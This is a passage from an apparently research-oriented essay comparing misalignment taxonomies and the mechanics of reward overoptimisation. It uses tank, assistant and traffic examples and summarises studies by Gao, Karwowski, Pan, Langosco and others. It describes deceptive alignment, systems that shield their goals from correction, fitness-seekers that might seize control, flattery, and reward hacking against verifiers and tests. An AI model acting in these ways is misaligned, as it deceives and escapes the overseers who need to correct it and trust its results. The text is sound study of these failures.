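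The three objectives can include amounts as well as outcomes. In another of the team's experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but they destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals consistent with its training, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them. They place the agent in the middle because it shifted somewhat towards apples once the monsters were gone, but less than an agent trained on the long episodes. An analyst using this scheme can record how far a policy overdoes something, if someone has specified how much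 of it the ideal and design objectives call for.

### By the relation between two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues classify only mesa-optimisers, which are networks that run their own search. Pseudo-alignment is agreement with the base objective that holds reliably only in training, and they divide it into proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment. The classification does not consider the designers' intentions, since the base objective and the mesa-optimiser's own objective both belong to the machine-learning system.

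*Proxy alignment* means pursuing something that was correlated with the base objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors. Its sweeping cleans the floor as a side effect, but it will scatter the dust again if it can, so that it has more to sweep. Another robot values dust in its vacuum cleaner and cleans floors because that is the easiest way to get dust. It will stop cleaning them if it finds that the soil in a potted plant is easier to collect. The proxy and the base objective can also share a cause. Running a pump both fills a tank and makes a noise, so a controller that values pump noise will fill the tank as long as making the noise also pumps water into it.

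Deceptive alignment is a form of proxy alignment in which a mesa-optimiser serves the base objective only because it expects training to change its own objective if it scores badly.

*Approximate alignment* occurs when a network cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns a near copy. For example, a tank controller that can represent water levels only in steps of four units might have a target of twelve instead of ten. In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake or limitation makes a misaligned system behave well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff that exists, and which cleans rooms because it believes that this destroys the dirt. It will stop cleaning once it learns otherwise. Such a mistake can also hide over-pursuit. A controller whose objective is to have as much water as possible, but which wrongly believes that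 the tank bursts above ten units, will fill it to ten every morning until someone corrects the belief.

This classification covers what a system pursues much better than how strongly it pursues it. Hubinger and colleagues assume in their formal summary that a mesa-optimiser chooses the best policy for its objective. Multiplying that objective by four then doesn't change the policy unless something competes with the objective, such as a KL penalty. But a controller that weighs the water four times too heavily against the penalty will usually overshoot the optimum during training as well, and a mesa-optimiser whose objective disagrees with the base objective during training isn't pseudo-aligned. Of the three categories, only approximate alignment obviously covers a small error in strength.

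### By cause

Ngo then refines this into what he calls Framing 1.5, which sorts failures by their cause and so avoids having to apply the old reward function in the new environment. Outer failures come mainly from incorrect training rewards, and inner failures mainly from *inductive biases*, the tendency of a learning process to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well. Both factors contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if a few easy corrections would have been enough, and clearly inner if the biases were so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have prevented it.

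The two tank floods now get the same label, although they got different ones when Ngo sorted by behaviour. The supply never delivered more than ten units during training, and up to ten units both formulas give more reward for more water. Replacing x with −(x − 10)² would therefore not have discouraged the controller from leaving the valve open until the water stopped. If the designers can score only the water level, and only on the training mornings, both floods look like inner failures.

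However, a small deduction for leaving the valve open would have prevented both floods, so designers who could have scored the valve's position might call the floods outer failures. Ngo accepts that the boundary between inner and outer failures moves as designers learn to reward more things, and he mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activity. He sees the moving boundary as an advantage of the definition, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

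Ngo applies similar reasoning to systems that keep learning after release. If the designers could quickly have trained a misbehaving system to stop, he attributes the misbehaviour mainly to the rewards they gave during deployment and calls it an online outer alignment failure. If the system's goals would have survived many corrections, he attributes it to the system's earlier training or its biases.

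*A misalignment taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the causes more finely, into five inner kinds and two outer ones. The kinds can overlap, and a system may have several at once. The table uses the water tank to give an example of each.

| Kind | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precocious (inner) | A half-trained system wants something outside training, realises that it is misaligned and protects its goal from correction | A controller wants to send water to a neighbour's pond, and fills the tank properly until the engineers stop adjusting it |
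| Perfect-correlate (inner) | The system learns to pursue something that always accompanied the objective in training | A controller tries to keep the sensor reading at ten, whatever the real level |
| Gradient (inner) | A bias in the training updates pushes the system away from the objective | The engineers cap the size of each update, so the controller learns no more from a flood than from a small spill |
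| Overfit (inner) | The system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goals do not | A rattling pipe happened to precede dry days in training, and the controller now overfills whenever it hears a rattle |
| Underfit (inner) | The system does not follow the objective even in training | A controller still averages twelve units when training ends |
| Capabilities-based (outer) | Training that rewards ability overrides the training meant to align the system | Rewards for pumping quickly outweigh the lessons about flooding |
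| Volition-based (outer) | Some limit on the alignment training stops it from rewarding exactly what the designers intended | Tired inspectors give full marks to any tank that looks full |

"Overfit" and "underfit" here describe how well the system learned its goal, not whether it over-pursues or under-pursues that goal, which is why the underfit controller in the table can put in too much water. The post's suggested remedies also address learning: more training examples or a smaller model for overfit misalignment, and a larger model or longer training for underfit misalignment.

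A commenter on *A misalignment taxonomy* would move gradient misalignment to the outer group, and the author agreed that its place isn't obvious. The post also sets aside "human misalignment", in which the designers' intended goal is itself wrong. For example, ten units might suit the farm but dry up the river. None of the four standards for judging the tank controller can reveal this error, because the most demanding of them is the designers' own intention.

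For language models, *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) sorts departures by the training signal behind them:

- Models that learn to imitate human text pick up human vices. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, for example, tried to convince a journalist to leave his wife.
- Models trained on human approval flatter people, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did.
- Models trained with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, may do anything that satisfies the check. The post's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
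- Models trained on the approval of another language model learn to trick it, especially on difficult tasks where the judge is easily confused.

The post's rule of thumb is that the more developers use one of these signals, the more of the corresponding misalignment they get, but it doesn't specify how much more. One commenter objected that imitation explains why the Bing chatbot had human vices, but not why it had them so much more than other chatbots of its time. Naming the training signal doesn't explain that difference in strength.

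### By motivation

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares three kinds of motivation that could each lead a system to do about as well as possible under the selection its developers apply. A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants a close cause of selection, such as reward. A *schemer* wants some further result of being selected, such as long-term power. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motives that happens to produce equally successful behaviour.

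Redwood Research describes three main types of fitness-seeker. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants high reward on the current episode, where an episode is the set of actions that share a reward with the one it is choosing. It would exploit a bug that let it overwrite the reward used to update it, even if its work failed every test and the developers' log showed a low score.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the reinforcement that its current action will receive. In basic reinforcement learning, this depends on the return:

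$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return, at least without discounting, and the two types behave identically. They behave differently if the developers add a separate approval score to each action. Suppose an action would gain two points of approval but lower the shared reward by one point. A return-on-the-action seeker takes it because the action's return rises by one point, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker turns it down.

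A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the system deployed after training, and will give up reward to achieve this. Redwood Research suggests distinguishing it from a reward-on-the-episode seeker with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control over its own training in a sealed environment. In theory, a reward-on-the-episode seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even though this may stop the developers from deploying it, while a deployment-influence seeker would behave well to avoid discovery. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that it won't.

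None of these motives determines how much of an outcome a system will produce, so predicting the amount also requires knowing the reward function. A reward-on-the-episode seeker trained on −(x − 10)² has reason to fill the tank to exactly ten units, while one trained on x will flood the pump room.

Strength appears as a variation within each type. Some training algorithms limit how far one step can change the probability of an action, so beyond some point extra return brings no extra reinforcement. Redwood Research suggests that a system trained this way might value return only up to a limit. For example, suppose it can choose between a guaranteed return of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of 200. The gamble has an expected return of 20, so a system with no limit takes it. If returns above 10 count as 10, the gamble is worth only 1, and the system takes the guaranteed 10.

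A system may also have other motives. Redwood Research describes fitness-seekers whose drive to score well weakens as they become more confident that they are not in training. Such a system might pursue its score in a test and act on a different motive in deployment. So even classifying it correctly would not give us a single number for how strongly it seeks reward.

Such systems might be easier to manage if they want only a limited amount. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that developers could satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources, and could offer them most of what they want in exchange for cooperation. But it also predicts that sufficiently capable fitness-seekers would probably seize control to guarantee they get what they want, even if providing it would take few resources. How much a system wants is therefore separate from how far it will go to get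 it, and the three types don't distinguish between the two.

### By how far training shapes desires

Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI with two learning processes, one that learns how the world works and one that adjusts the system's desires to fit its reward function. The second process over-sculpts the desires if it runs long enough, and leaves them under-sculpted if it stops too early or in the wrong situations. Byrnes associates over-sculpting with specification gaming, which means exploiting a flawed reward, and under-sculpting with goal misgeneralisation.

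A system can keep its own desires from changing. An AI might avoid experiences that would give it new desires, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. This is good if the designers like the desires the AI already has, since it keeps those desires from being corrupted, but otherwise it makes them harder to correct.

Under-sculpted systems are harder to predict. To predict what a fully sculpted system will do, one can study its reward function and look for ways to exploit it. An under-sculpted system's desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used in training. Byrnes sees a more serious danger in desires that rest on vague concepts. An AI that wants "human flourishing" may meet a situation that fits some associations of the phrase and violates others, and its designers have little control over how it decides.

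Over-sculpting does not always involve over-pursuit. If x in the reward −(x − 10)² is the true water level, an over-sculpted controller fills the tank to ten units, as the designers want. If x is a sensor reading, the controller may jam the sensor at ten, and the tank could then be flooded or empty.

Byrnes doubts that stopping training early, a standard remedy for overfitting, would solve this problem. It would work if a system learned the intended desire first and the reward's errors later. But he expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people show annoyance when they catch it misleading them, so the unwanted desire would be there from the start. He instead examines approaches that block or limit particular updates to desires in particular situations, but he doesn't claim that any of them solves the problem.

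### Five cases compared

The chat assistant with three features can show how the schemes differ. Its designers want examples and caveats at a strength of one and no change in greetings, and with β = 1 the full training objective matches that intention. Suppose the assistant behaves as intended in training and then departs from it in deployment in one of five ways:

- In unbiased excess, examples and caveats both rise to a strength of four.
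- In selective excess, examples rise to four and caveats fall to zero.
- In the pursuit of an unrewarded correlate, examples and caveats stay at one, but greetings rise to two because they often accompanied good answers in training. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level is a similar case.
- In the neglect of a rewarded outcome, examples stay at one and caveats fall to zero.
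- In incompetence, the assistant produces garbled text.

Ngo's four outcomes distinguish high from low reward, but he does not set a threshold. The table counts a score as high if it is at least as high as the intended policy's, which is 1.462 on the training reward and 1.240 on the full objective. The pseudo-alignment row assumes that the assistant is a mesa-optimiser and gives the nearest category. Where a scheme allows several causes, the table gives the simplest one consistent with sound training rewards.

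| Scheme | Unbiased excess | Selective excess | Unrewarded correlate | Neglect of a rewarded outcome | Incompetence | Place for strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes, scored by training reward | Outer (1.964) | Outer (1.482) | Outer (1.462) | Inner (1.231) | Capability failure | No |
| Four outcomes, scored by full objective | Inner (0.758) | Inner (0.879) | Inner (0.912) | Inner (1.120) | Capability failure | No |
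| Ideal, design and revealed objectives | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner | No clear revealed objective | Yes, if the objectives state amounts |
| Pseudo-alignment | Approximate | Approximate or proxy | Proxy | Approximate or proxy | Outside the scheme | Only as an error in representing the objective |
| Faulty rewards or inductive biases | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner | Outside the scheme | No |
| Seven causes | Overfit | Overfit | Perfect-correlate | Overfit | Outside the scheme | No |
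| Types of fitness-seeker | Fits a reward-seeker | No clear type | No clear type | No clear type | Outside the scheme | Within each type |
| Extent of sculpting | Over-sculpted | Under-sculpted | Under-sculpted | Under-sculpted | Outside the scheme | No |

The first two rows classify unbiased excess differently. It earns the highest training reward of the five but, leaving aside garbled text, the lowest score on the full objective. Its score of 0.758 is even below the reference model's 1.000 before any training, because the KL penalty exceeds the reward gained from the extra examples and caveats. Ngo's definition refers to the reward function, so the first row is the more literal reading. On that reading, even the assistant with too many greetings is an outer failure, because the extra greetings didn't lower its reward, though greetings were never part of that reward.

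The labels in those two rows also don't depend on the size of the excess. Whether an assistant's strengths for examples and caveats are both two or both eight, it is an outer failure when judged by the training reward and an inner failure when judged by the full objective. The sculpting row separates unbiased from selective excess, but only because Byrnes compares desires with the reward alone, and the unbiased assistant fits that reward more closely than the selective one.

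Most of the rows leave out information an engineer would need to decide what to fix. Pulling the policy back towards the reference model helps with unbiased excess, because it lowers both strengths together, but it won't repair selective excess, because the reference model uses caveats less often than the designers want. Yet Ngo's classification by cause puts both assistants under "inner", and the list of seven causes puts both under "overfit". The ideal, design and revealed objectives at least let an analyst write the strengths down. In both the ideal and design objectives, examples and caveats each have a strength of one. In the revealed objective, both have a strength of four for the assistant with unbiased excess, while the assistant with selective excess has four for examples and zero for caveats.

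## Why does optimising a reward harder end in worse results?

None of these schemes predicts when further training will start to make a policy worse, as it does in proxy overoptimisation. Researchers study this decline by scoring each policy with both the training reward and a stand-in for what the designers want. The policy gets worse at what the designers want, usually while its training reward is still rising.

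### How selection favours errors

Suppose a chat assistant writes many answers to a question and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The top answer usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, and the score is their sum:

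$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error both average zero and have the same variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is only 1.

The answer is worse than its score suggests, but in this model a higher score still means higher expected quality. Selecting harder would therefore raise expected quality by less than the score suggests, but would never lower it. Quality falls only if the errors grow as selection becomes stricter. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, it may have learned that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the assistant towards lengths that the data didn't cover, where extra words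 no longer help but the score keeps rising.

Both effects are versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues call the first regressional and the second extremal, and expect that the second mainly caused the declines they observed. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

### The fitted curves

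Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

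They used two methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model stays the same, but it writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

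$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the penalty weight in the full training objective. The score is zero for the initial policy.

If α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score is d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where the score peaks at 2.5. By d = 10 the score has fallen back to zero. With these invented coefficients, nobody would reach the peak in practice, because a d of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers per question.

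The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, where the gold score is about 1.36. Putting the best-of-n coefficients into this formula would move the peak beyond d = 8,000, so coefficients estimated for one method can't be used for the other. The team found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise.

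The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the team says it probably doesn't hold there. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score declined more slowly. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

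The gold reward model only stands in for human judgement, and the proxies might share some of its mistakes. Optimisation could then exploit those mistakes without lowering the gold score. People also sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they wanted, and this experiment doesn't account for that.

### Why the true reward can turn

The curves show the decline but not its cause. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation for environments with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces. Because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, a reward function is a direction through the solid.

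A farm with two pumps has the same geometry. One pump waters vegetables and uses two units of battery charge an hour, and the other waters a lawn and uses one. The battery holds twelve units. The engineer's reward gives a point for each hour that either pump runs, but the designers value an hour of watering the lawn only a quarter as much as an hour of watering the vegetables. Suppose training always changes the pumps' running hours in whichever direction raises the reward fastest.

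| Stage | Vegetable hours | Lawn hours | Training reward | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery limit reached | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Training reward at its maximum | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

At first, training increases both pumps' hours equally, which raises the reward and benefits the designers. Once the battery limit is reached, the only way to raise the reward is to give up an hour on the vegetables for two on the lawn. That trade adds a point of reward but leaves the designers half a point worse off. The engineer's formula was just as wrong from the start, but the error did no harm until the limit was reached.

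The angle between the two reward directions measures how much they disagree, and here it is about 31°. If the designers had valued the lawn more than half as much as the vegetables, the angle would have been under about 18° and the second stage would have helped them too. Karwowski and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a decline is less likely when the proxy is closer to the true reward. They also prove that each time a boundary forces a change of direction, the training reward rises less per unit of movement than before, which makes a decline more likely late in training.

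Experiments in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees used proxies that blended the true reward with a second random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. That figure depends on the mixture of environments and proxies tested, so it isn't an estimate of how often deployed systems behave this way. The pattern can occur without a neural network or a learned reward model, since these experiments computed policies directly.

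The geometry also gives a rule for stopping. If the designers know that the angle between the training reward and the true one is at most θ, they should stop as soon as the reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the reward vector. On the farm, that length is about 1.41, so for θ = 31° the threshold is 0.73. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 in the first stage and 0.45 in the second, so training stops when the battery limit is reached, which gives the designers their best value of 5.

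If the designers had wrongly believed that θ was at most 10°, the threshold would have been 0.25, and the rule would have let training continue to the worse result. The rule can also stop training too early. If the lawn were worth four times as much as the vegetables, instead of a quarter as much, the angle would again be 31°, so the rule would stop at the same point, with a value of 5, when continuing would have brought 12. With a correct bound, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule suits designers who care more about avoiding a decline than about getting the best result, and have some independent way to bound the error.

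### Can designers find a proxy that is always safe?

A proxy is *unhackable* if raising it never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues show that designers can almost never avoid these calculations by choosing such a proxy. If the policy may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

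The example of a cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. The owner values three clean rooms equally, at one point each, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe, since it never prefers a worse set of rooms. But suppose the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on 90% of days. This policy is worth 1.9 points to the owner but earns only 0.9 from the proxy, while cleaning only the attic gets one point from each. A robot that switches to cleaning only the attic therefore raises its reward and leaves the house dirtier.

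Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't rule out hacking, because the proof works for any set of policies that includes all the small variations on one of its members. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of distinct policies, but this gives little reassurance about neural networks, because training adjusts their probabilities almost continuously.

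The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that no training run would produce. In the battery example, the flawed reward was a good guide for a long stretch of training.

### Larger policies and the traffic experiment

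More capable policies can find strategies that weaker ones miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies of different sizes in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In one traffic task, a policy controls cars that must merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the training reward measures average speed.

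The smaller policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while the larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose ten cars all move at 25 metres per second when they merge smoothly. If one waits on the ramp and the other nine speed up to 30, the average speed rises to 27, although the waiting car never arrives. The larger policy therefore scores higher on the training reward. The smaller policy served commuters well only because it hadn't found the best way to earn its reward, like the tank controller that was trained on x and stopped at ten units.

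Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards and varied the policies' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In five cases, the true reward fell as policies became more capable. In four of those five, the policy's strategy changed suddenly at some size. In the traffic environment, extrapolating from the smaller policies would have given little warning of the change.

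Greater ability did no such harm with the other four rewards. In the Atari game, for instance, one reward encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the designers' measure was the game score. Larger policies usually flew better, survived longer and scored more. (A few agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it was safe.)

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have found that policy size made little difference. Their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. But they compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, on a task where no separate strategy like parking on the ramp is known to have been available to the larger policy. I would not take their result as evidence that size is harmless in general, because the traffic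 experiment is a direct counterexample.

### What a KL penalty does

Developers of language models usually try to prevent overoptimisation with a KL penalty, which makes the policy less likely to produce unusual answers of a kind the reward model has never scored.

When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like ending training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

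A penalty on distance from the starting model works only if the policy must move far to exploit large errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when these errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² among the starting model's answers. One answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. A policy could give one of those answers once in every thousand questions and otherwise behave like the starting model. This would raise the average score by roughly 1,000 points or more, while the KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.02.

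If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2 points. Heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty because it grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, while the error grows much faster. Users still get the starting model's answers 99.9% of the time, so the huge score brings them almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that a weaker penalty brings real gains if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so their heavy-tail result shows what a penalty can't guarantee but doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

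Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh feedback during optimisation. If developers do this k times, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gold score of βd log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the earlier peak of 1.36. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested these assumptions.

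### Newer measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asks how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. The team trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

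where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, a larger K therefore brings nothing unless M grows too. Data is an expensive way to raise this ceiling. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%. The suggested K grows with the logarithm of M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

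The measured peaks fit this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't establish the exact formula, though the square root fits better for the larger ones. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they support the older finding that more data allows more optimisation, but they don't retest what Gao and colleagues found about policy size or KL penalties in reinforcement learning.

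Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The models deteriorated at high KL divergence, often before training had gone through the data once.

### Automatically checked answers

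Developers now also train language models on tasks where a program called a *verifier* checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. The reward is one if the answer passes and zero otherwise. No answer can be overrated by more than one point, so this reward can't have heavy tails, but it can still be wrong.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide answers into correct ones, rejected ones and *hacks*, which are wrong but pass. The average reward is the share of answers that pass, including both correct answers and hacks. Suppose this share rises from 60% to 80% during training, while hacks grow from 50% to 70% of the passing answers. The reward has gone up by a third, but correct answers have fallen from 30% to 24% of all answers.

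Two mechanisms can increase the proportion of hacks, even though a hack receives no more reward than a correct answer. Common hacks get more reinforcement because the policy produces them more often. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also happen to favour hacks over correct answers. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on the initial share of hacks among passing answers. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

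The team then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of answers passed and 2.2% were correct. The setup was deliberately bad, with a crude verifier and a model the team had already fine-tuned on a mixture that was 30% hacks. The result shows that reward and correctness can separate this far, but it doesn't measure how far they usually do.

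In theory, a KL-penalised optimum keeps answers with equal rewards in their original proportions, so it would inherit the starting model's mixture of hacks and correct answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) attributes the departure from this prediction to how models are trained in practice, in small steps on parameters shared by all prompts, often with little or no KL penalty. Hacking increased when the verifier made the same mistake on more prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the step size.

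Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't expose hacks. The answers, rewards and updates would be the same whether all the passing answers were correct or some were wrong. A KL penalty also uses no information about correctness, so it can't guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. The proof excludes outside knowledge, however. A programmer who reads the code may see at once that it only satisfies the tests.

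Independently checking even some answers can help a lot. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues added a correction based on the true labels of audited answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened a verifier in seven ways and scored every attempt with an exact one. They report that an audit of the verifier, together with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. Both methods require knowing the right answer at least some of the time.

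### What a falling score leaves open

A fall in the true score means that the policy has become worse by the designers' standard, but the policy could have either followed a bad reward or departed from a good one. An engineer can tell which happened only by also scoring the same behaviour with the training reward. Gao and colleagues plotted both scores and found that the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, so their policies were still earning reward.

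The digit task is harder to classify, even with both scores. The verifier gives full marks both to a policy that always answers correctly and to one that always copies the hint. A model that ends up at 2.2% correct has therefore not departed from its reward, but the reward did not favour wrong answers over correct ones either. The starting mixture and the training updates determined which policy the model learned.

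## Why are some outcomes over-pursued and others neglected?

A falling true score doesn't show which outcomes a policy is over-pursuing and which it is neglecting. Four mechanisms can cause this imbalance. Two are faults in the reward. A learned reward may give credit for steps towards a goal as if they were the goal, and a reward may leave out things that people value. The other two can occur even when the reward is correct. The policy may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, and training may teach some parts of the reward faster than others.

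### Correlates of reward

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. Because the coin was always against the end wall in training, the agent could have learned either to reach the wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going through it every time.

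The training algorithm also produces a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward to guide changes to the policy. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall, and in other tests the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. Because the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall while the policy had learned to go right, an engineer who used the critic to infer what the policy was pursuing would have been wrong.

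Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Larger regions helped, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels made a big difference. This may be because going right can fail completely when the coin could be anywhere in the level, whereas going to the corner still brings the agent close to any cheese placed nearby.

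In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). This is a failure only if the designers cared more about shape than colour. The training reward never distinguished the two, so it can't be used to judge the agent's choice.

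The last environment contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while keys earned nothing by themselves. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to earn a reward. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

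Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for this kind of failure. The training environments must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new environments, and they must contain something that correlates with reward during training but not later. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, which also depends on what is easy to learn. A correlate may be easier to learn than the real goal because it depends on simpler features or because it occurs more often, as picking up keys does.

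The agents over-pursued unrewarded outcomes, such as moving right or collecting spare keys, and under-pursued rewarded ones, such as getting the coin or opening chests. These are the bottom left and top right cells of the four-cell table. Except in the case of the ambiguous gem, the training reward and the intended goal agree, so the outcomes are over- or under-pursued by either standard, and a faulty reward isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

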